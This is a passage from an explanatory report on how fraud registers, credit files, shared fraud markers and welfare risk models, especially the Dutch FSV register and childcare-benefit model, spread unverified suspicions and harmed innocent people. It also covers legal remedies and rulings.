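The benefits department took 117 days on average to deal with a signal. It found that about 1,200 people had been entitled to their benefits. Someone should then have deleted or corrected their entries, but KPMG found that FSV had almost no way to record the result of an assessment. The department deleted the signals of only 21 of 9,084 people.

Like FSV, a separate watch list outlasted the investigations. Officials put 4,343 people on it, almost half the group, often very quickly. From then on, the computer sent every new application or change of circumstances to an official to check by hand instead of processing it automatically. Automatic processing takes almost no time, but 3,849 people waited more than 30 days for a manual check, and 308 of them waited more than a year. People stayed on the watch list for 4.8 years on average. Of the roughly 1,200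 people found to be in the right, about 400 remained on it afterwards.

A second list blocked final decisions on people's benefits. It kept 4,269 people waiting more than a year to learn what they were entitled to.

Clearing a person did not automatically correct their FSV entry or remove their name from the watch list, each of which required a separate step. Discord's wrongly banned users had the same problem, but they knew about the bans. People in FSV noticed the delays and refusals but usually did not know that the register existed.

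PwC notes that one registration in FSV could also lead to another. Officials could consult FSV when deciding whether to investigate a new signal. An earlier signal should have counted for little if an investigation had found it groundless. But FSV rarely recorded how investigations ended, so an official could easily have mistaken a rejected suspicion for a second piece of evidence.

### Copies inside and outside the tax authority

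Even a thorough clean-up of FSV would have missed many copies. In its early years about 4,500 employees could read the register, and the tax authority did not cut that number to about 1,000 until May 2019. Users could export whole lists, and a button marked "Word" turned a person's entry into a document. FSV did not log exports, so nobody can trace them. The benefits department told PwC that it had cleaned its shared drive, but PwC then found more than 25 extracts from FSV there. Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023), a letter to parliament from the junior minister responsible for the tax authority, mentions another 47 internal e-mails with spreadsheets that mostly showed whether people were in FSV.

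Other departments used the entries in their own decisions. According to the Belastingdienst, the small-business department sometimes treated an FSV entry as a risk factor when deciding whether to give someone a VAT number. But PwC found no sign that data passed between FSV and the benefits department's risk-scoring model.

There is less evidence of harm outside the tax authority. The Belastingdienst's *Rapportage Meldpunt FSV-Gegevensdeling* (2024) counts 300 e-mail disclosures of information from or about FSV, naming 510 people. The organisations that received them checked how they had used the information and found no consequences for anyone.

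Because e-mails don't record what was said by phone, the tax authority also opened a hotline in June 2023 for people who suspected that their FSV data had been shared with others. It received 506 reports, many from people who had been refused help with debts or had faced extra checks. The tax authority did not trace any of these reports to shared FSV data.

This is reassuring, but the recipients of the e-mails were judging their own conduct, and neither party may have a record of a phone call from years ago. The law also barred the tax authority from asking other organisations about a person's FSV data, so people had to request their own files. The tax authority acknowledges that it cannot rule out other disclosures.

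### The label of intent or gross negligence

Collection staff needed a formal reason to refuse a payment plan, usually that the person had acted with intent or gross negligence (*opzet of grove schuld*). The tax authority used this phrase for two different findings.

Investigators could conclude that someone had wrongly claimed a benefit through intent or gross negligence, which led to a fine of 50% or 25% of the amount, or a criminal referral in serious cases. The tax authority could also conclude that someone was to blame for letting a debt build up, partly by checking whether they had answered earlier requests for information. The law sets different criteria for the two findings, but PwC saw staff treat them as one, so someone who had ignored a letter could end up with the same label as someone who had lied on a claim.

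Officials also applied the label by default, regardless of FSV, when a benefit debt was above a certain amount, usually reported as €3,000. But the size of a debt is weak evidence of intent. Benefits depend on income, so a family that is slow to report a pay rise can run up a debt without lying, and a large benefit produces a large debt.

The government's internal audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, investigated these thresholds because nobody knew all the amounts staff had used, or when they had used them. It also looked into complaints from parents who had been accused of fraud when they sought help with their debts. Two junior ministers presented the audit to parliament with a covering letter in July 2021 (Staatssecretarissen van Financiën, 2021).

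In many cases, nobody can now check whether the label was justified. PwC estimated that officials had blamed about 1,000 people for their debts without leaving a report to explain why.

The US state of Michigan automated the fraud finding itself. From October 2013, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS, which compared claimants' information with employers' records. If the two disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If no answer came within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without human review. The state then demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings, it concluded that about 93% had not involved fraud. In the Netherlands, collection staff misread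 a tick and treated a suspicion as a finding of fraud. Michigan's collection officials could read the MiDAS record correctly and still punish an innocent person, because the system had already recorded a finding of fraud.

### How much harm came from the register

PwC concluded that FSV had contributed to people's problems but was not the root cause. It blamed the benefits department for working unpredictably, handling essentially identical cases in dozens of different ways, often without proper safeguards. KPMG also found, as far as it could establish, that registration was not the main cause of the financial effects.

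Some of the worst harm did not depend on anyone misreading FSV. The benefits department stopped payments to about 500 people without establishing that they had received money they were not entitled to. In about 250 cases it stopped the payments on the day it entered the person in FSV, and PwC found no sign of an earlier investigation. About half of these cases came after 2016, the year the department announced a policy against doing this. About 500 people who sent in evidence never received a reply.

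Many of the signals pointed to a real error. About 64% of the cases ended in a finding that the person had received a benefit they were not entitled to, and 13% ended in the person's favour. The outcome of the other 23% is unknown. In a parliamentary debate in September 2022, the state secretary said that the tax authority had rightly corrected 114,000 tax returns from people in FSV.

Neither figure shows how many people committed fraud. "Unduly" meant only that the person was not entitled to the amount received, so it also covered a family that reported a pay rise late. PwC did not judge whether the suspicions were justified.

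Even the 64% may be too high. About 4,000 of the roughly 5,800 cases with that finding contain no report showing how the official reached it. Where a report existed, it often showed that the department had revised its original assessment in the person's favour. A second review would probably have changed some of the cases without reports too.

The tips that arrived after FSV closed are another reason for caution. The tax authority stopped processing them, so they piled up in mailboxes. According to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, staff examined a sample in early 2023 and found many too vague or poorly supported. Before 2020, the two tax departments would have entered such tips in FSV on arrival.

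PwC is probably right that better investigations would have prevented more harm than better software. But the register made poor investigations more harmful. It let collection staff act on a colleague's suspicion without seeing how little investigation supported it, and it kept the suspicion available long after the case ended. PwC expected that only about 1,100 of the 9,084 people, or 12%, had suffered no material consequences from FSV and the department's handling of their cases.

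### The fine and the compensation

The Dutch data protection authority found that FSV violated the EU's privacy rules on lawfulness, purpose, accuracy and storage. The register contained wrong and outdated information that officials had never corrected or erased. In April 2022 the authority fined the finance minister a total of €3.7 million, its largest penalty until then.

The government has been working on compensation since 2022. Kuipers and colleagues describe the plans as they stood by early 2023:

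| Group | Proposed redress |
| --- | --- |
| No effect found, or an ordinary tax explanation (about 220,000 people) | A letter of apology |
| Tax return possibly selected because of origin or religion (about 11,000 people) | Reversal of any correction to the return |
| Privacy harm, such as very long supervision | €375, or more if the person can show greater harm |
| Refused a debt settlement but accepted for one later | €500 for each half-year of delay |
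| Refused a settlement, then entered the stricter statutory scheme | €500 once |
| Refused a settlement, then faced forced collection or bankruptcy | Cancellation of debts to the tax authority, among other measures |

Most people in the register would therefore receive an apology and no money. Members of parliament objected that the plan left people to prove their losses, which is difficult for someone who never knew they were in the register.

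It is unclear how many people lost a debt settlement because of FSV. In 2022 the government estimated 5,000 to 14,000. Kuipers and colleagues, citing a tax authority document from October 2023, put the number at almost 900 for the group that suffered the gravest consequences, such as refused settlements and payment plans. The two figures may not cover the same people, but the tax authority's method would tend to produce a low count.

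The Belastingdienst explains that a computer runs each person's data through a series of rules. If the collection department's records show that a refused settlement was justified, the Belastingdienst concludes that FSV played no part. If someone was refused a payment plan but had no 1x1 tick, it attributes the refusal to something else. Staff then examine by hand only the cases where the rules indicate a possible effect.

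The first rule relies on the judgment of the department that had misread the tick, so the search for damage from inherited verdicts itself relies on one. The second misses anyone an official turned down because of the "fraud" box or a comment in the entry's free-text field. To test the rules, tax authority staff could review a random sample of the people for whom the computer found no effect.

The state secretary hoped to start paying compensation in the first quarter of 2024, but the payments first needed a legal basis. The government drafted a separate bill for people wrongly refused an out-of-court debt settlement. Its title describes the compensation as *onverplicht*, meaning the state pays without being legally obliged to. The government was still referring to the bill in its reports to parliament in 2026, six years after the tax authority switched FSV off.

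## Credit files and shared fraud markers

The Dutch tax authority was not supposed to share its fraud records with other organisations, but credit bureaus share records as a business. They collect reports on how people repay their debts and sell them to lenders, landlords and employers, who often know little else about the applicant.

The United States has three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has studied how accurate their files are. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) explains that about 30,000 *furnishers*, such as banks and debt collectors, voluntarily send the bureaus records on some 200 million people. A bureau matches each record to a file by comparing names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Because Social Security numbers are often missing or mistyped,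 the bureau will accept one that does not match if the other details fit well enough, so a record can end up in a stranger's file. A statistical model then turns each file into a credit score, which predicts the risk of lending to that person.

Suppose a bank wrongly records a missed payment and reports it to all three bureaus. Three files now contain the error, and each feeds a score. Lenders often combine the three reports, so the missed payment seems to have three sources, although it came from one bank. A lender that buys only the score can't see the missed payment. It also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

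A credit score can be wrong even when the credit file is accurate. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports a settlement over a coding error that gave lenders inaccurate scores for three weeks in 2022. Correcting an entry in the file would not have helped the affected applicants.

### TransUnion's terrorist alerts

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez and his wife chose a car at a Nissan dealership and agreed on the terms. The dealer ran a credit check, and the salesman refused to sell Ramirez the car, saying he was on "a terrorist list". TransUnion had put an alert on the first page of his credit report because his name matched a Treasury Department list of people with whom Americans may not do business.

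The alert named two men on the list. The appeals court's opinion, reprinted in TransUnion's *Appendix* (2020) to its Supreme Court petition, gives their birth dates as they appeared on the report. One was born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s, while Ramirez was born in 1976. The salesman could have seen from the report that Ramirez was probably neither man, but he refused to check further and eventually sold the car to Ramirez's wife. Businesses have a reason to treat even a weak match as proof, because they risk a heavy fine if they deal with someone on the list and lose at most a sale if they turn away an innocent customer.

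The match was weak because the software compared only first and last names. For other records, such as tax liens, TransUnion required at least one more detail to match. It had already lost a similar case brought by Sandra Cortez, and in 2010 an appeals court pointed out that the company could have compared birth dates. TransUnion then changed "match" to "potential match" and required names to be identical, which cut the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%.

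Even a false-alert rate of 0.5% is far too high when almost nobody is on the list. Suppose TransUnion checked 200 million people, and the software flagged all 100 who were on the list (an invented number) and 0.5% of everyone else. It would produce about a million false alerts, and only about one alert in 10,000 would be correct. Also requiring the full birth date to match would leave about 50 false alerts, if birth dates were spread evenly over 55 years. Real lists are messier, and some birth dates are incomplete. But TransUnion could not show that any alert it had sold was correct.

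Ramirez also had trouble finding out about the alert. TransUnion's staff repeatedly told him by phone that there wasn't one. The company then mailed him a credit report without the alert, followed by a separate letter that mentioned the match but did not explain how to dispute it. TransUnion removed the alert after he wrote to the company on a lawyer's advice.

Between January and July 2011, 8,185 people, including Ramirez, asked for their own credit reports and received the same kind of letter. Ramirez sued on behalf of all of them. The total number of people wrongly marked was almost certainly much higher, because TransUnion had sold the alerts since 2002 and most people don't ask for their reports.

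A jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of the group could not sue for damages in federal court. As Howe explains in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*, the Court found a concrete harm, similar to damage to a person's reputation, to the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses during those months. TransUnion had not sent out reports on the other 6,332. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their alerts to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News.

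The comparison to a letter in a drawer has some force, since a lender can't refuse a loan because of an alert it never receives. But TransUnion kept its files in order to sell reports from them, and it sent out the reports of almost 23% of the group in less than seven months. At that pace, it would have sent out more than half within two years (fewer if the same people kept applying for credit). The ruling also weakens the incentive to correct an error before it reaches anyone, when a correction does the most good.

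Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that violating a right Congress had given to individuals should be enough for a lawsuit. People the ruling shuts out of federal court may still be able to sue in state court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021).

The case ended in December 2022 with a $9 million settlement. The rest of the group could claim a share only by proving that their reports had reached someone else, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ramirez Case Reaches Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2023).

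### How many credit reports contain errors

For the FTC's main study, published in 2012, researchers reviewed 1,001 people's credit reports with them by phone, looking for errors that could affect a credit score. They drafted dispute letters for the participants to send, and at least eight weeks later they obtained new reports to see what the bureaus had changed. FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit score, calculated the scores before and after.

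| Result | People | Share of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported an error that could affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Saw their score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk category | 52 | 5% |

The CDIA, the bureaus' trade association, emphasises the 5% figure, the share of people who might have paid more for a loan because of an error. The 21% figure better measures how often the bureaus changed something in a person's files. Both rates are high for a system of this size, since 5% of 200 million people is 10 million.

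The study counted an error as confirmed only if a bureau changed the report. It therefore missed errors that a bureau wrongly refused to correct. It may also have counted some accurate entries as errors, because bureaus must delete anything they can't verify. The participants were volunteers, and people who suspected an error had more reason to take part.

The researchers later interviewed 121 people who had disputed at least one item without getting it changed. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right, and 84 still believed something was wrong, though half of the 84 had decided to give up. The interviews can't establish who was right, but they suggest that neither the bureaus' decisions nor the consumers' complaints are a reliable guide to whether an item is accurate.

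### What happens in a dispute

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bureau must forward a consumer's dispute to the furnisher within five business days, along with all relevant information. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must then correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises these companies, sued Experian in January 2025 over how it handles disputes. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) describes the process. Experian sends the furnisher a one-page electronic form with a three-digit code for the consumer's reason, sometimes adding a short description or supporting documents. The furnisher replies with a two-digit code indicating that the entry is accurate or that Experian should change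 or delete it. The two companies typically have no other contact about the dispute.

The codes used to send credit disputes to lenders can omit the borrower's specific complaint. Suppose a lender agreed to accept part of a debt as full settlement, but its records still show the rest as unpaid. According to the CFPB, Experian's website tells the borrower to choose "Account paid in full". Experian then sends the lender a code that means only that the borrower disputes the account's status or history. Experian's staff use a separate code for settlements when disputes arrive by phone or mail. A lender that receives the general code may look up the account, see an unpaid balance and confirm it.

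This confirmation is nearly worthless as evidence if the furnisher has only reread the disputed record. As an invented example, suppose the entry has a 50% chance of being correct, given the borrower's documents. If the furnisher confirms 98% of correct entries and 90% of wrong ones, its confirmation raises that chance only to 52%. If it checked the settlement agreement and its bank records instead, it might still confirm 98% of correct entries but only 10% of wrong ones, and its confirmation would raise the chance to 91%. Experian could receive the same code in both cases.

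The CFPB alleges that Experian accepted furnishers' answers even when they made no sense. In one example, the furnisher reported that a borrower had first fallen behind a month after paying off the debt. It also alleges that Experian ignored evidence in its own files, such as records of a bankruptcy or a settlement payment, and did not check inexpensive outside sources such as court records. Experian denies the allegations. A judge refused in October 2025 to dismiss a revised complaint, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in 2026, according to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*.

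A successful dispute may not last either. A lender may delete a disputed debt and then sell it to a debt collector, who reports it again. According to the CFPB, Experian's checks block a deleted entry only when the company that first reported it tries to restore it. The FTC study suggests that this was once rare. When the researchers checked 202 corrected files a year later, only two people had a deleted item back on their reports. But the check would have missed debts that returned later, and the sample was too small to measure a rare problem precisely.

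Sometimes a correction fails even after the furnisher admits the mistake. In 2020, Experian's software allegedly rejected furnishers' attempts to remove people wrongly listed as joint users of an account. Staff reviewed the cases by hand but still left the error in more than 1,700 files.

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, lost about 85 points from her credit score over a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. ProPublica (2026) reports that all three credit bureaus told her they had verified the debt as hers. If they all asked the same loan company, the three verifications count as only one piece of evidence. Sheppard sent TransUnion a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she did not owe the money, and the company replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the request had come from her. She sued the bureaus in January 2026.

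TransUnion had 171 people responding to disputes about 38 million items in 2021. If they had handled every item by hand, they would have had about half a minute for each. TransUnion says it has hired more staff since.

### The bureaus' reply

The bureaus argue that many disputes are illegitimate, because credit repair firms charge people to challenge accurate debts. If a bureau deleted every disputed entry, people could erase real defaults and lenders would have less reason to trust the files. The furnisher also has the original account records, which the bureau never sees, so asking the furnisher first makes sense.

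According to the FTC, by the end of 2013 the credit bureaus had started letting consumers upload evidence, and the new dispute system required lenders to look at any documents attached to a dispute. The CFPB acknowledges that Experian's policy is to forward relevant documents but alleges that staff sometimes don't.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, is harsher about how bureaus treat furnishers' answers. In *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), it compares a credit bureau to "a judge who always rules for the defendant". Furnishers probably don't always confirm their own records, since 79% of the people who filed disputes in the FTC's study got at least one change. But researchers helped those people find the errors and write the letters. Most consumers have to do this themselves, so they may do worse.

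### Complaints in 2025 and 2026

More recent figures mostly count complaints, which cannot show how many files are wrong. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. These complaints cover all financial products, but most concern credit reporting. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) attributes part of the longer-term growth to credit repair firms, social media advice and people who complain repeatedly. It adds that AI agents make the figures even harder to interpret. One person can also complain about several companies at once.

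The FTC's count of credit-report complaints fell by 93% in 2025, but Money found that this was because the CFPB had stopped sharing its data with the FTC.

The bureaus' responses are just as hard to interpret. Experian resolved nearly 20% of CFPB complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025, according to ProPublica. By October 2025, TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as before the summer. Credit files did not become 20 times more accurate in a year. Experian and TransUnion attribute the decline to the large volume of complaints from third parties, but Equifax receives such complaints too, and its relief rate did not show a similar decline. In January 2025, shortly before the Trump administration cut back the CFPB's enforcement, Equifax had agreed to a legally binding order from the agency to improve its investigations. This suggests that pressure from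 the regulator strongly affects the relief rate.

The share of complaints in which the three credit bureaus reported relief had also dropped earlier, from 25% in 2019 to less than 2% in 2021, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2022). A low relief rate, like a low overturn rate on a platform, is therefore poor evidence that the original entries were right.

The bureaus differ widely in how often they confirm that a consumer has complained to them before. About 90% of the consumers in the CFPB's analysis said they had already disputed the problem with the bureau. Experian confirmed this about as often as consumers reported it, but Equifax did so in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Only Equifax reported finding any furnisher errors in its first investigations. If the other bureaus don't record these errors, they will find it harder to tell which furnishers' data needs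 more checking.

### Fraud markers at British banks

Credit files contain mostly ordinary facts, such as balances and late payments. British banks also share suspicions of fraud through Cifas, a non-profit organisation with more than 775 members. A member that suspects a customer of fraud can file a marker in the National Fraud Database, where other members will find it when the customer applies to them. According to Cifas' *Information for consumers*, the marker can stay there for up to six years.

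A bank does not need a conviction or proof of fraud to file a marker. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, explains this in *DRN 3619227*, a decision about Halifax. But the bank does need more than a hunch. In *DRN 6166928*, a decision about HSBC, the ombudsman cites Cifas's rule that a member needs a reasonable suspicion, supported by "clear relevant and rigorous evidence".

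This standard is stricter than the one the Dutch tax authority applied to FSV, but a marker that meets it may still be wrong. According to Cifas, members recorded more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, and 59% involved identity fraud. If 1% of the other 90,000 or so cases were mistakes, about 900 people would have a false record from those six months.

The database also lists victims of identity fraud and people at heightened risk of it. A member's software must check the type of each record, because treating every entry as a sign of dishonesty would punish victims.

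Cifas makes a reasonable case for sharing fraud markers. Without sharing, a fraudster caught by one bank could go to the next. Its *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* argues that the database lets members spot risks in real time, at little cost and with little inconvenience to applicants. But the process is fast partly because members don't investigate each case again.

According to Wikipedia, specialist staff at the receiving firm used to examine every warning. It quotes Cifas as saying that members may now make automated decisions and "immediately decline facilities to subjects who are deemed an immediate fraud risk". A bank that does this treats another member's suspicion as its own verdict. An innocent person who applies to ten such banks can be refused by all of them because of a single mistake.

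The Halifax customer told the ombudsman that she could not get credit from other lenders because of the marker. The ombudsman considered whether Halifax had enough evidence to file it, and agreed with an investigator whose conclusion the customer had disputed. The HSBC decision also concerned the filing bank's evidence. These cases show that a customer has to challenge the original bank's evidence, even if the harm comes from refusals elsewhere. They do not settle whether another bank may refuse someone because of a marker without looking into it.

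According to Mondaq's *Cifas markers and how to challenge them*, a customer who wants a marker removed should first contact the member that filed it. If that fails, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers* explains that the ombudsman can examine the member's conduct but cannot hear complaints against fraud prevention agencies. Complaining to each bank that refused an application would leave the marker in place for the next application.

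Customers also need to know what they are accused of. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5623832*, a woman said she could not provide evidence in her defence because she didn't know why the firm had filed the marker. The ombudsman called filing one "a serious step" with potentially severe consequences. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* give people a right to know how members made decisions about them. That right would be most useful if each refusal named the member that filed the marker and the conduct it alleged.

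### When a score counts as a decision

In December 2023, the EU's top court, the Court of Justice, ruled on who is responsible when one company assesses a person and another acts on the assessment. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not disclose how it weighted the data because it considered the weighting a trade secret.

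EU privacy law restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone. The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans.

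The Court wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank how the score worked. The bank usually doesn't know, and the bureau, which does, would not have to explain.

The ruling does not ban credit scores. A company may still make automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards allows them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

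The ruling also doesn't cover every score. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that follows it automatically, but only as information at a bank that weighs it against the applicant's income and savings. SCHUFA responded that most of its clients consider the score important but not decisive on its own. A regulator could test this claim by comparing scores with outcomes at each bank. If a bank's staff sign every decision but almost never depart from the score, their signatures are weak evidence of independent judgment.

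The same reasoning could apply to a fraud marker if software generates it and banks in the EU refuse people because of it. A marker that an employee files after a real investigation is different, because the assessment is not solely automated.

On the same day, the Court ruled on old information in SCHUFA's files. When an insolvent person is released from their remaining debts, German courts publish this in a public register, which deletes the entry after six months. SCHUFA had copied these entries and kept them for three years. The Court held that a credit bureau may not keep its copy longer than the public register keeps the original. SCHUFA had already shortened the period to six months while the case was pending.

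In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what people can demand to know about an automated decision, in a case involving the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the bureau had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. If the bureau claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see. The bureau could explain the decision by telling her how different data would have changed the result. That would show someone with a wrong entry in their file whether the mistake had affected the decision.

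## Welfare-fraud models trained on past investigations

If officials decided some past cases wrongly, a model trained on those decisions can give a new applicant a high risk score even though every fact it has about her is correct. The mistake is in other people's files, so she can't find it by checking her own, as she might after a credit bureau explains which entry lowered her credit score.

Welfare offices usually train these models on the results of earlier checks. Each example combines what the office knew about a claim, such as the family's income, with an official's conclusion about it. A new claim gets a higher score the more it resembles claims that officials marked "incorrect", whatever their reasons.

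Suppose officials check 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent, 150 contain honest mistakes and 800 are correct. They catch all 200 problems but also mark 80 correct claims as incorrect because a document is missing. The training data then contain 280 claims marked incorrect, of which only 50 (18%) are fraudulent. If people who read little Dutch are more likely to miss the letter asking for the document, the model can learn to treat poor Dutch as a sign of an incorrect claim. It would then be poor at predicting fraud even though it predicted the labels well.

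How officials chose the 1,000 claims also matters. Officials distort the labels when they check the groups for different reasons, judge them by different standards, or count every unchecked claim as correct. Checking one group more often than another does not by itself distort the labels. If officials pick claims at random within each group and judge them correctly, the share they find incorrect will be close to the true share in both groups.

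### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

From April 2013 to November 2019, while colleagues were looking people up in FSV, the Dutch benefits department used a risk classification model for childcare and rent benefit. Each month, the model scored every claim from 0 to 1 before the department paid out. The State Secretary for Finance told parliament in November 2021 that the average score was 0.05 and that more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials checked as many of the highest-scoring claims by hand as they had time for.

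Staff built the model from claims that officials had already checked. They regularly added new examples over the years, including claims the model had selected and others that staff had picked at random. After each update, the software recalculated how much weight to give dozens of indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. It also weighed indicators in combination. For example, in a childcare claim, it is normal for two people to be registered at one address if one is a child, but unusual if both are adults. Because of these combinations, the department cannot say how much any single indicator added to people's scores over time.

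A high score delayed the first payment on a new claim by a month, and sometimes by several, but did not lead to an automatic refusal. People already receiving the benefit kept the old amount, but the department held back any increase they had asked for. The official who checked the claim saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection, so he could not simply copy the model's assessment.

Until October 2019, according to a second letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, officials could reject a parent's whole claim and demand the money back if some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of the childcare costs. The department also sometimes lost the evidence parents sent in.

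The benefits service, which succeeded the department, later examined a sample of these files for *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The sample included 100 childcare claims that officials had stopped after the model selected them. The officials had asked for information in 92 of these cases and received no reply, or an incomplete one, in 88. They sent a reminder in only 6 of the 88, although the law required one before they could stop a benefit. In most of these cases, then, the result shows that the office lacked some papers, but it is weak evidence about whether the parent was entitled to the money. The department trained the model on results like these as examples of incorrect claims.

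### Nationality

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. The department included it partly because a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands and claimed benefits in their names, and partly because staff had found more errors in claims from people without Dutch nationality. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in 2020 that using the indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, its report, confirms the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority says it had used the indicator since 2013, but it kept no records of the earlier training.

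The nationality indicator lost influence as staff added more correct claims from people without Dutch nationality to the training data. The department dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. This doesn't fit the simplest account of a feedback loop, in which a model selects more people from one group for checks, officials find more errors among them, and retraining raises the group's risk scores further. Retraining can also weaken a prejudice that staff built into the first version, provided that most of the extra claims checked are correct and officials recognise them as correct.

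In late 2019, staff examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year, after the model had stopped using nationality as an indicator. People without Dutch nationality were still over-represented, as were single parents and families with incomes below €20,000. A later analysis found that another indicator, "leeftijd-BSN", also had a discriminatory effect. The name suggests that it measured how long someone had held a Dutch citizen service number, which would be shorter for most immigrants. The minister pointed out that low-income families receive the largest benefits, which explains part of the pattern, but she could not rule out bias.

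### How much of the feedback loop is documented

The minister's two letters show that past findings were used as training data. When staff built the model in 2013, they used cases from FSV's predecessor as examples, after checking and correcting them. FSV had no automatic connection to the model, but many people in FSV were also on the watch list, and the results of manual checks on them also went into the training data.

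A groundless tip about one family could therefore affect other families. An official responds to the tip by putting the family on the watch list, a colleague checks the family's next change of circumstances, and a missing receipt makes the claim count as "incorrect". The model then has one more example labelled "incorrect" with that family's income, address and household, and gives similar families slightly higher scores. Each of these steps was normal practice at the department.

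It is unknown how much this changed the scores. The letters do not give the share of examples that came from people on the watch list. Measuring the effect would require retraining the model without those examples and comparing the results, but the department says it cannot reconstruct the selections. *Look and You Will Find It*, by Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen, explains how retraining can reinforce biased selection and cites the Dutch scandal. Its simulation assumes that analysts always label fraud correctly, but many of the labels in the Dutch case were doubtful.

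When the department began developing a replacement in 2020, it decided not to reuse its old examples, evidently because it had doubts about them. It tested the new system on 500 rent-benefit claims. The system looked for specific oddities, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. The official knew why the system had selected a claim and told the claimant the reason.

### Were people selected by the model treated more harshly?

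The model selected almost 93,000 claims from more than 80,000 people, and officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases. In a December 2024 study, the benefits service examined whether officials had treated these people more harshly than people they checked for other reasons. Staff who had never handled the model's selections went through 2,400 files, half of them selected by the model, and two outside professors reviewed the method and results. For childcare benefit, the comparison group was claims officials had checked because the amount was high.

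| Childcare claims | Selected by the model | Selected for a high amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official asked for information | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Reminder sent after no reply or an incomplete one | 71 of 221 (32%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |
| Official phoned the claimant or a third party | 96 of 600 (16%) | 77 of 600 (13%) |
| Flagged for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 (39%) | 186 of 600 (31%) |
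| Entered in FSV within a year | 17 of 600 (3%) | 24 of 600 (4%) |

The study found no sign of harsher treatment. The childcare benefit figures mostly support this, but the comparison failed for rent benefit, which accounted for about 67,000 of the selected claims. The service had chosen claims from people an official had earlier flagged for manual checks. Officials asked for new information in just 12 of 600 cases because they had recently examined most of them.

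The study also left out the most damaging consequence, the label of intent or gross negligence, because it had no figures for the comparison groups. Officials gave that label in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases the model selected, or about 12%.

Even a perfect comparison between the people the model selected and others who were checked would not have shown whether officials judged both groups too strictly. If they did, the people the model selected were still much worse off than people who were never checked. The reviewers recorded what officials had done and did not judge whether the decisions were right. Some were clearly wrong. In the childcare sample, 67 people whom the model had selected filed an objection or asked for a review, and 46 won.

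The flag for future checks was the clearest difference between the two groups. It can also leave a claimant selected by the model marked as suspect after the case closes. It rarely had much effect, though. Officials asked for new evidence from only 7 of the 233 flagged claimants whom the model had selected. The service has since deleted all flags more than a year old.

### Rotterdam

Much more is known about how a model in Rotterdam worked, because the city gave the model and its code to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used the model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked. During some home visits, officials reportedly counted toothbrushes.

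The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood and about 20 measures of language. Some inputs recorded caseworkers' opinions, even of a person's appearance. An offhand judgment by one official could therefore count towards a fraud investigation by another.

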